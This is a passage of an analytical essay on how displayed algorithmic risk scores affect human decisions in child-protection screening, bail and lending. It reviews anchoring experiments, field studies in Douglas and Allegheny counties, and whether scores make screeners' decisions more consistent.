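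To estimate *r*, a researcher needs the official's own estimate, the score and the eventual outcome in many cases. Agencies usually have only the score and a yes-or-no decision. If the screener in the example investigates whenever her estimate exceeds 30 percent, she will close the case at 26 percent and investigate at 38, so anchoring changes the decision. If her threshold is 25 or 40 percent, both estimates lead to the same decision, and a researcher can't detect the anchoring from the records.

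Researchers can distinguish anchoring from informing in two ways. They can display a number that contains no information, so any influence it has is anchoring. Or they can vary whether people see the score before or after the other evidence, because someone who weighs the evidence properly should reach the same answer either way.

### Random numbers and criminal sentences

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a number from a wheel of fortune, either 10 or 65, and asked whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower (Englich 2006, *Blind or Biased?*). When people then estimated the percentage, their answers tended toward the number they had seen.

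Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, tested anchoring in legal professionals. In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had shoplifted from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They also read a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences.

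In case some participants had not believed the warning, the researchers had junior lawyers themselves roll dice that were loaded to produce the same two demands. Of these lawyers, 79 percent said the number was irrelevant to their decision, yet those who rolled the higher demand still gave longer sentences. Experience did not reduce the effect in this research. According to Englich, experienced judges differed from junior lawyers only in being more confident.

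These experiments show that legal training does not prevent anchoring, but they differ from a risk score display. The random demand and the sentence were both in months, while a child protection score runs from 1 to 20 and the decision is yes or no. Englich notes that anchoring depends on whether the number and the judgment concern the same dimension, so the effect may be weaker when they don't. The experimenters also made participants compare the demand with their own view before sentencing, which few agencies ask of their staff. Later experiments were closer to ordinary court conditions. In one, a spectator shouted for the judge either to give the defendant five years or to set him free, and the sentences again shifted toward the suggestion.

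Another experiment suggests how anchoring might also affect a yes-or-no decision. Participants who had seen a high demand thought of incriminating arguments more easily than those who had seen a low one. A high risk score could likewise lead a screener to notice anything in the file that supports an investigation, even if she never converts the score into a probability.

### When the number is informative

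Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, studied real predictions instead of random numbers. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They asked 1,156 people to forecast whether defendants would be rearrested or miss court, and 732 to forecast whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each person read 40 short profiles of real cases, estimated the chance of the outcome in each from 0 to 100 percent, and earned more for accurate forecasts.

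Green and Chen randomly assigned people to different displays. Some saw no score, some saw the score with the profile, and some made their own forecast before seeing the score and could then revise it. Accuracy here is one minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 1.

| Forecast | Accuracy for defendants | Accuracy for borrowers |
|---|---|---|
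| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown with the profile | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own forecast first: before the score | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Own forecast first: after the score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The tool was more accurate than people working without it, so by the formulas above its best average weight was more than one half, whatever the correlation between their errors. Green and Chen's measure of influence is the same *w*. Among participants who saw the score with the profile, when the tool predicted a higher risk than unaided people did, the average weight was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. Participants therefore gave the score too little weight on average, the opposite of anchoring. Groups that matched the tool's forecast more often were also more accurate.

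Participants also accepted the tool's unfavorable scores far more readily for Black defendants than for white defendants, a difference that an average weight across all defendants would hide.

Green and Chen also found that participants generally did not rely on the score more in cases where it turned out to be more accurate. They take this as a sign that people cannot judge when to trust a tool, but the test is very demanding. If the tool correctly gives a defendant a 30 percent chance of misconduct, its accuracy for that case will be 0.91 if he commits no misconduct and 0.51 if he does, and no participant could know the outcome in advance.

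People who recorded a forecast before seeing the score made slightly better final forecasts than people who saw the score immediately, by 0.008 for defendants and 0.011 for borrowers. Recording a forecast first also reduced the racial difference in the score's influence from 0.38 to 0.07. Compared with people who never saw scores, about two-thirds of the total improvement for defendants and three-quarters for borrowers was already present in the first forecast, before people saw the score for that case.

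Green and Chen think people had learned how to predict from the scores in earlier cases. For borrowers, the forecasts people made before seeing the score improved sharply after the first case, which fits that explanation. The improvement could also have come from effort, if people became more careful once they realized they would see the tool's answer after giving their own.

These participants were not officials, and they had little information about each case beyond what the tool used. A judge who has heard from a defense lawyer, or a screener who has read the new allegation, has information the tool lacks. The best weight for these officials to give the tool's score may be well below one half, so weights that were too low in this experiment could be too high in a courtroom or a screening meeting.

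### Why Douglas County shows the score last

Before Douglas County introduced its tool, its staff and the developers debated when to reveal the score. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that the possible benefits of showing it first were saving time and reducing confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. Showing it last might encourage critical thinking. Some feared that a team that saw a high score at the start would screen the referral in without further thought.

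About three months before the launch, staff practiced on recent referrals, deciding each one before they saw its score. They agreed strongly that the scores made them look beyond the allegation, and several times they said they would have thought differently without the score. The county then ran a four-week trial. Teams saw the score before their discussion in the first part of the trial and after a preliminary decision in the second part, and the county chose the second arrangement.

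Four weeks is too short to measure how the order affected decisions. If the county received 2,000 referrals a year, as in the earlier example, the trial would have included about 150 referrals, 75 for each order. It could have reliably detected only a difference of more than 20 percentage points in investigation rates. Staff could say which order they preferred, but people are bad at judging whether a number has anchored them, as the dice experiment with lawyers showed.

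### What teams did when they saw the score

Eiermann and colleagues studied how the arrangement worked soon after the launch. The county filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings covered 207 referrals. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral, including 3 on the family's history, 4.5 on the new report and 3 on the initial discussion. Teams with access to the tool were supposed to open the score only after that discussion.

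Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with its view. Teams noted the score and moved on. Scores near the middle frustrated them. One team that couldn't decide whether to investigate opened the score, found an 8, and learned nothing from it. A caseworker in another meeting called 12 "a very neutral number." For each score, the screen also showed the percentage of children with that score whom courts later removed from home. That figure was below 5 percent for every score under 9, but teams discussed only the score itself.

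When the score contradicted them, they usually explained why it was wrong. Some of their reasons were good. The tool did not take the new allegation into account, so a child with a fresh injury and no history would get a low score. They also knew when a family already had a social worker. Other reasons were guesses. Several people expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the Douglas County tool did not use them, and others blamed high scores on the tool being too sensitive to alcohol, without evidence that it was.

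Two decisions changed. In the first, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After a score of 16, one member argued that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team screened the referral in. In the second, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After a score of 20, a member was uncomfortable doing nothing, and the team asked the colleagues handling the open referral to combine the two.

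Both changes could be sensible updating. The first team was already undecided, and even a small weight on a high score should tip a close decision. But the first case also resembles the mechanism in the dice experiments, because a member returned to the most incriminating detail in the report after seeing the high number. Either process could have led people to say what the transcripts record.

### Two changes out of how many?

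Fewer than 207 referrals had a score, but Eiermann and colleagues do not say exactly how many. They say only that a subset went to teams with access to the tool, and some of those had no score because of the after-hours gap. The earlier figure of two changes per hundred assumed that half of the referrals had scores, and even then the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent. If only a quarter had scores, the figure would be about 4 percent.

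Even the number of scored referrals is too large a denominator for measuring how teams responded to disagreement, because teams have no reason to change a preliminary decision that the score supports. If 20 of those referrals had an extreme score that conflicted with the team's view, teams changed their decision in one in ten of those cases. To estimate *w*, researchers would also need to know how strongly the team held its first view.

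Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between scores and final decisions (−0.02 in log-odds per point, standard error 0.04), and they read this as confirmation that scores did not lead teams to reconsider. The test only weakly supports that conclusion. The margin of error allows an increase of about 0.06 per point, which would make the odds of investigation three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The test also doesn't compare these decisions with ones made without seeing the scores. If Douglas County's teams would otherwise have investigated high-scoring families less often than others, as teams in the western county did, seeing the scores could have moved their decisions substantially toward the scores and still produced a flat relationship.

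The transcripts are better evidence against a crude form of anchoring, in which a team sees a high number and defers to it. One team screened out a report of suspected neglect despite a score of 19, and a caseworker surprised by a score said that scores mostly did not change what they thought. The teams seem instead to have anchored on their own preliminary decision, accepting every score that agreed with it and looking for faults only in those that did not. Some had hoped to avoid this confirmation bias by showing the score first.

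Some of the remaining influence may have come from supervision. One team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to screen out a referral "because of the score," and the county planned for managers to review high-scoring referrals that teams wanted to close. A team that changes its decision to avoid such a review is responding to the score's consequences rather than using the number as evidence. The teams also knew researchers were filming them, which may have made them defend their reasoning more carefully than usual.

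### Credit committees that knew a score was coming

A randomized trial at a Colombian bank separated the effect of seeing a score from the effect of expecting one. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, worked with BancaMia, which makes small loans to small businesses. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists discussed each application. If the committee could not decide, it sent the application to a regional manager or told the loan officer to collect more information, both of which were expensive for the bank.

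During a four-month pilot in eight branches, a research assistant randomly assigned each application to one of three conditions as the discussion began. In the first, the committee never saw a score. In the second, it had the score from the start. In the third, it made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could revise the decision. The score summarized information already in the application file, so in principle it gave the committee no new information.

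| | No score | Score at the start | Score after a provisional decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Committee reached a decision | 89.0% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Average discussion time | 4.7 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Approved, of those decided | 99.7% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Approved amount as share of request | 97.9% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Loans in default after 12 months | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

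Scores reduced the share of applications that committees left undecided by about 40 percent. Among committees that received the score late, most of this improvement came before anyone had seen it. After adjustment for the kind of application, these committees were 3.9 percentage points more likely than those without scores to reach a provisional decision, and 5.2 points more likely to reach a final one. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that about 75 percent of the effect came from expecting the score. This share is imprecise because the 3.9-point estimate has a standard error of 1.9.

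Committees almost never changed their provisional decisions after seeing the score. Paravisini and Schoar write that no provisional decision was reversed, but their appendix lists eight changes in 523 applications. In seven, the committee had planned to refer the application to the regional manager but approved it instead. In the eighth, it changed an approval to a referral.

Committees also worked 16 percent longer on average, after adjustment, when a score was available, and the extra time went mainly to the applications that took longest. This suggests that expecting a score made people think harder about difficult cases. They may have wanted to avoid looking careless when their decisions were compared with the score, or felt safer deciding when a score could later justify the loan. Paravisini and Schoar cannot tell which, although pay did not depend on the score.

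A simpler explanation for part of the result is that provisional decisions were not binding, so committees risked less by making them than committees whose first decision was final. But if committees had been deciding casually, they should have changed their minds more often after seeing the score, and they changed only one of 491 provisional approvals and rejections.

The bank trial complicates comparisons between shown and hidden scores, because a screener who expects a score may read the file differently before it appears, and that effect will look like a response to the number. In Douglas County, teams with access to the tool knew that a score would follow their preliminary decision. Comparing their preliminary decisions with those of teams without access would show whether the expectation alone changed them. Expecting a score could have the opposite effect from the one at the bank, because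 access to the tool slightly shortened the work on each referral in the Douglas County trial.

### Does it matter when the score appears?

The bank's trial also directly tested the effect of order by randomizing whether a committee saw the score before or after its first decision. If people had anchored strongly on the score when it came first, the two groups should have reached different results. Both groups approved almost the same share of applications, lent similar amounts and had similar default rates. The only clear difference was that committees changed the length of the loan by an average of 2.4 months when the score came first and 3.2 months when it came last. With more than a dozen outcomes to compare, chance could easily produce one such difference.

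However, these are averages, which might stay the same even if committees anchored on the score, because they would lend less to applicants with bad scores and more to those with good ones. A stronger test would compare how steeply the approved amount fell as predicted risk rose when committees saw the score first and when they saw it last. Paravisini and Schoar do not report this comparison. The bank's low rejection rate also left little room for a score to change a yes-or-no decision.

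Evidence from child protection cannot show whether a displayed score anchors decisions, because no trial there has randomly varied when workers see the score while keeping the rest of the process the same. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Northampton supervisors, who received the score alongside the case records, responded to high scores, whereas Douglas County's teams saw the score last and seldom changed their decisions. This difference is consistent with an early score having more influence, but the counties also differed in the stage of the case, the people deciding and the tool. Larimer County is a partial counterexample. Its teams could open the score before they agreed on a response, but Grimon and Mills did not find that access to the score made the teams' decisions follow it more closely.

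Wrong scores provide a better test than differences between counties, but a response to a wrong score is not necessarily anchoring. The screener in the first example gives the score its best weight of 0.2. If a software fault adds 10 points to the score, her estimate will rise by 2 points. That is not an error of judgment, because she could not have known about the fault. Only a larger rise would be anchoring. In Allegheny County, Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that understated scores reduced investigations at all, though most of the errors were too small for the study to rule out a moderate effect.

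The field studies suggest that strong anchoring on a plain risk score is unlikely where staff discuss the case before they decide. They do not rule out milder anchoring, which most of them never tested for. A change toward the score, such as the one in Northampton, is consistent with both anchoring and good use of new information. If decisions did not change, officials may have given the score its proper weight, which may be close to zero when they have just read the same records, or they may have wrongly ignored it.

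The order of display probably affects which error is more likely more than it affects the average decision. A team that sees the score first may let it influence how they read the file, while a team that sees it last may defend the view they have already stated. Englich similarly suggests that defendants might do better at trial if the defense spoke before the prosecutor, because defense lawyers unknowingly move their own recommendations toward the prosecutor's number.

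An agency could test for anchoring without showing anyone a false number. Many agencies replace their models every few years, and the old and new versions often give the same family different scores. The agency could show the score from a randomly chosen version and vary whether it appears before or after the discussion. When the score comes after, each worker could give a percentage before and after seeing it. Comparing responses to the two versions would show how far the number itself moves people. Later outcomes would help show how much weight each version deserved, though removals would be a poor measure because they depend partly on what the agency decided.

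## Do displayed scores make decision-makers more alike?

A family's chance of being investigated can depend on who reviews the call. A risk score is the same whoever reads it, so agencies hope that displaying one will make their staff decide more alike. The evidence that it does is weak. In Allegheny County, the racial gap in decisions varied less from screener to screener after the county introduced its tool, but some of that change may be due to chance. A comparison of the county's busiest long-serving screeners found no clear change. No published court study appears to have measured how much judges differed from one another before and after they received scores.

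### How decision-makers differ

Suppose two screeners separately review the same 100 referrals. If one screens in 60 and the other 40, they differ in severity. If each screens in 50 but they choose different families, they differ in how they rank cases. If one of them reviews the same files a month later and changes some decisions, that screener is inconsistent. Inconsistency also makes screeners disagree with each other, so it is easily mistaken for a lasting difference in how they rank cases.

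An agency can estimate severity from ordinary records by comparing workers' screen-in rates, if it assigns calls by rotation or adjusts for the kinds of calls each worker takes. It must also allow for chance, because even if all workers would screen in half of their calls in the long run, rates based on 100 calls each would vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

Differences in how workers rank cases are harder to measure because usually only one person or team decides each case. Researchers can compare workers' score gradients or racial gaps, but these capture only differences related to the score or to race. Measuring the other differences requires several people to review the same cases.

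The direct way to measure a person's inconsistency is to give them the same case twice without their recognizing it. An easier way is to fit a rule to their past decisions and check whether it predicts later ones. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) applies this idea to misdemeanor bail, examining whether simple rules describe each judge's decisions and stay the same over time. If no rule fits, the judge may be inconsistent, or may be responding consistently to something missing from the records.

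### What a shared score could change

A score ranks cases, so it should mainly reduce inconsistency and differences in how screeners rank cases. It does not set the level of risk that justifies an investigation. If one screener investigates when the chance of removal exceeds 10 percent and another when it exceeds 20, they will still disagree about a family when both are told its chance is 14 percent. A default such as Allegheny's mandatory flag provides a common threshold, so it could also reduce differences in screeners' severity, though only for flagged referrals.

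Even the effect on ranking depends on how similarly people use the score. Suppose again that each worker's final estimate is a weighted average of their own estimate and the score. For a given case, let *m* be the average of the workers' own estimates, *σ* the standard deviation of those estimates, and *S* the score. Let the weight on the score average *w* and vary between workers with a standard deviation of *τ*. If the weights are unrelated to the workers' own estimates, the variance of their final estimates is

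*σ*²[(1 − *w*)² + *τ*²] + *τ*²(*S* − *m*)²

The first term falls as workers rely more on the score. The second is the disagreement added because some workers move further toward the score than others. Suppose *σ* = 10 points, *w* = 0.2 and *τ* = 0.2. When the score is 10 points above the workers' average, the standard deviation of their estimates falls from 10 to 8.5 points. When it is 30 points above, the standard deviation rises slightly, to 10.2. A score may therefore make workers' estimates more alike only when it is fairly close to what they already thought.

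### Racial gaps among 29 screeners

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 29 Allegheny screeners who each handled at least 20 calls before the rollout and 20 after it. For each screener, they subtracted the screen-in rate for referrals involving White children from the rate for referrals involving Black children. Several screeners had large gaps before the rollout. Afterward, the variance of the gaps across screeners was lower by a factor of 4.7. The researchers suggest that the tool may have moved the screeners with the most extreme gaps closer to the average.

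This is evidence about ranking, not severity. If one screener investigates 30 percent of both racial groups and another investigates 60 percent of both, each has a racial gap of zero.

Some of the spread must also be noise. A screener with 20 calls might have ten in each group. At a screen-in rate of 50 percent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. A screener who treated both groups identically could easily appear to have a gap of 20 points or more in either direction. With 500 calls, split evenly, the standard error would be about 4.5 points.

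A change in the number of calls per screener could therefore look like convergence. Suppose the true gaps had a standard deviation of 5 points in both periods. Suppose also that ten of the 29 screeners had only 20 calls each before the rollout, the other 19 had 500 each, and all 29 had 500 each afterward. The variance of the measured gaps would then fall by a factor of about 4.7, even though no screener had changed how they made decisions.

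The bias could also work in the opposite direction and hide some real convergence. The study's data cover more than six years before the rollout and about three years after it, so long-serving screeners may have had fewer calls in the later period, which would make their later results noisier. The article gives the minimum number of calls but not each screener's total, so readers cannot tell which direction is more likely. The researchers could settle this by subtracting the variance expected from chance, or by drawing the same number of calls for each screener from both periods.

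The gaps are also not adjusted for the type of allegation or caller. For example, a screener whose calls about Black children came more often from the police could have a large gap without treating similar families differently.

### A comparison of 11 screeners

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, in the county's first evaluation, expected the tool to make screeners more alike because it gives everyone the same information about a referral. They compared 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals both before and after the rollout, and adjusted for differences in the families. After the rollout, screen-in rates and the accuracy of screen-in decisions varied less between screeners, while the accuracy of screen-out decisions varied more. None of these changes was statistically significant.

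With 350 referrals per screener, chance has much less effect on each person's screen-in rate, adding an error of roughly 3 points. But 11 people are too few to measure a change in spread well. In a standard test with 11 people in each period, the variance would have to change by a factor of almost four to be statistically significant. The result is therefore compatible with substantial convergence. It also doesn't directly contradict the 29-screener analysis, which measured racial gaps instead of overall rates.

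Screeners also began making their own recommendations when the tool arrived, which could have increased the differences between them while the score was reducing those differences.

In the county's next evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) studied a later version of the model. They did not revisit consistency between screeners, which was no longer among their stated goals.

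### Veterans and newcomers

Both comparisons leave out anyone hired after the rollout. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) includes newer staff in its analysis of 28,736 Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. It compares 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before the tool was introduced, with 16 junior screeners who started afterward. Another 49 temporary or occasional screeners handled a quarter of the referrals.

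Among referrals with the same recorded characteristics, each extra point of the displayed score raised the chance of screening in by 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 percentage points for junior ones. Junior screeners were less likely to screen in referrals overall, but the estimated gap narrowed from about 10 percentage points at a score of 1 to about 4 percentage points at a score of 20.

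If junior screeners would otherwise have decided like their senior colleagues, the tool widened the difference in how the two groups ranked cases. It could also have made junior screeners more like one another, but Cheng and Chouldechova did not measure the spread within each group. The junior screeners had never worked without the tool, so there was no hidden-score comparison for them, and the difference in gradient may have other causes. The margin of error for that difference runs from almost zero to about 0.6 points.

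The way supervisors assigned calls may explain why senior screeners appeared to follow the score less. Some supervisors told the researchers that they gave more complex cases to experienced staff. The average shown score was nearly the same for senior and junior screeners, at 13.3 and 13.0, but complexity may depend on things the score does not measure. If the score is less relevant to complex cases, senior screeners would appear to follow it less even if both groups used it the same way.

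The temporary screeners' decisions followed the score about as loosely as senior screeners' decisions did, which complicates the idea that experience without the tool makes people rely on it less. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that people who seldom use a tool may also rely on it less, though they could not test this.

They also examined whether experience helped screeners cope with the fault that displayed wrong scores. Among unflagged referrals with the same displayed score, screeners were more likely to investigate when that score was too low, by 13.8 points for senior screeners, 14.8 for junior ones and 14.0 for temporary ones. The differences between these groups could easily be due to chance. As in the other studies of this fault, the affected families may have differed from the others in ways that all screeners could see.

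Despite this result, junior screeners may have relied on the score more than senior ones did. Most scoring errors were small. If each displayed point had 0.3 percentage points more influence on junior screeners, and the family's file had correspondingly less, a score three points too low would reduce their extra investigations by only about one percentage point, which the study could not have detected.

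Staff turnover could eventually make an agency's decisions more uniform even if no individual screener changes how they decide. As senior screeners leave, more of the workforce will have learned the job with the score displayed. Studies that follow the same people before and after a rollout will miss this convergence.

### Supervisors in the western county

In an appendix, Haim and Vaithianathan chart variation across the supervisors who led screening teams in the county that could show scores only in the morning, but they do not analyze whether that variation changed when teams had the score. They conclude that such tools can reduce inconsistent screening decisions, but their tests concern average decisions at each level of risk, not the spread between supervisors.

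Their regressions give a rough idea of how much supervisors differed. Adding a separate intercept for each supervisor raised the share of variation explained from 1.6 to 3.3 percent in the analysis of the tool's availability, and from 2.8 to 7.3 percent in the smaller analysis of its use. After the usual correction for the number of supervisors, these increases imply that the standard deviation of screen-in rates across supervisors was about 6 to 10 percentage points. The true figure is probably lower, because the correction treats the three or four children on a typical referral as separate decisions when they share one.

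This county would be a good place to study convergence if its session records were reliable. The same supervisor could lead a team with scores in one session and a team without them in another. Researchers could then estimate each supervisor's severity and score gradient under both conditions, and check whether supervisors were more alike when the score was available.

### Judges

The Dane County trial cannot show whether scores make judges more alike, because one commissioner conducted most of its hearings. Larger court studies have mostly reported average effects, but they suggest that judges differ widely in how much weight they give scores and recommendations. As the formula above shows, this can create new disagreement. *Judging Risk*, for example, found wide variation in Virginia. Cheng and Chouldechova cite a study of Kentucky in which judges in counties with a larger White population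 were more receptive to the recommendation to release low-risk defendants.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Stevenson's finding that, before Kentucky's 2011 law, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained than those in cities and suburbs. The gap later shrank, partly because the release rate outside rural areas fell from about 70 percent in January 2010 to 55 percent in January 2016. Legislators had not intended the more lenient regions to become stricter. The comparison doesn't show whether judges within a region became more alike, or whether risk scores contributed to the change.

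### Uniform decisions can be uniformly wrong

Screeners would agree perfectly if they all closed every referral, but they would miss every child in danger. Narrowing racial gaps could also do harm if the original gaps reflected real differences in risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore compared Black and White children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which they inferred from removals within six months among children left at home. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were roughly 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than comparable referrals involving White children. Afterward, the difference was 6 to 7 points. This suggests that part of the gap that disappeared was unwarranted, although removals are an imperfect measure of maltreatment because they also depend on the judgment of caseworkers and courts. Rittenhouse and colleagues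 note that this result shows decisions became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, so they also estimated how often screeners made mistakes.

A shared score can improve individual decisions and still make their errors more alike. Suppose ten screeners independently estimate the risk of the same kind of family, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each screener then averages their own estimate with the tool's score, whose errors are equally large and independent of theirs.

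| Standard deviation, in points | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| One screener's error | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Differences between screeners | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Error in the ten screeners' average | 3.2 | 5.2 |

With the score, each screener is more accurate and the group agrees more, but the group's average estimate is less accurate. Averaging partly cancels the screeners' separate mistakes, but it doesn't cancel a mistake they share because of the tool. When a family is reported repeatedly, a second screener working without a score may notice a danger that the first one missed. If the tool underestimates the risk for that kind of family, it will push both screeners toward the same mistake.

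Allegheny's data fault could have spread errors in this way, because a false zero in a family's record would have lowered the score for any screener who took the call. But screeners investigated families with understated scores at least as often as others with the same assessed score, so there is no sign that they all repeated the tool's mistake. If they had followed the score more closely, they would have agreed with one another more often, but they would also have closed more of these referrals.
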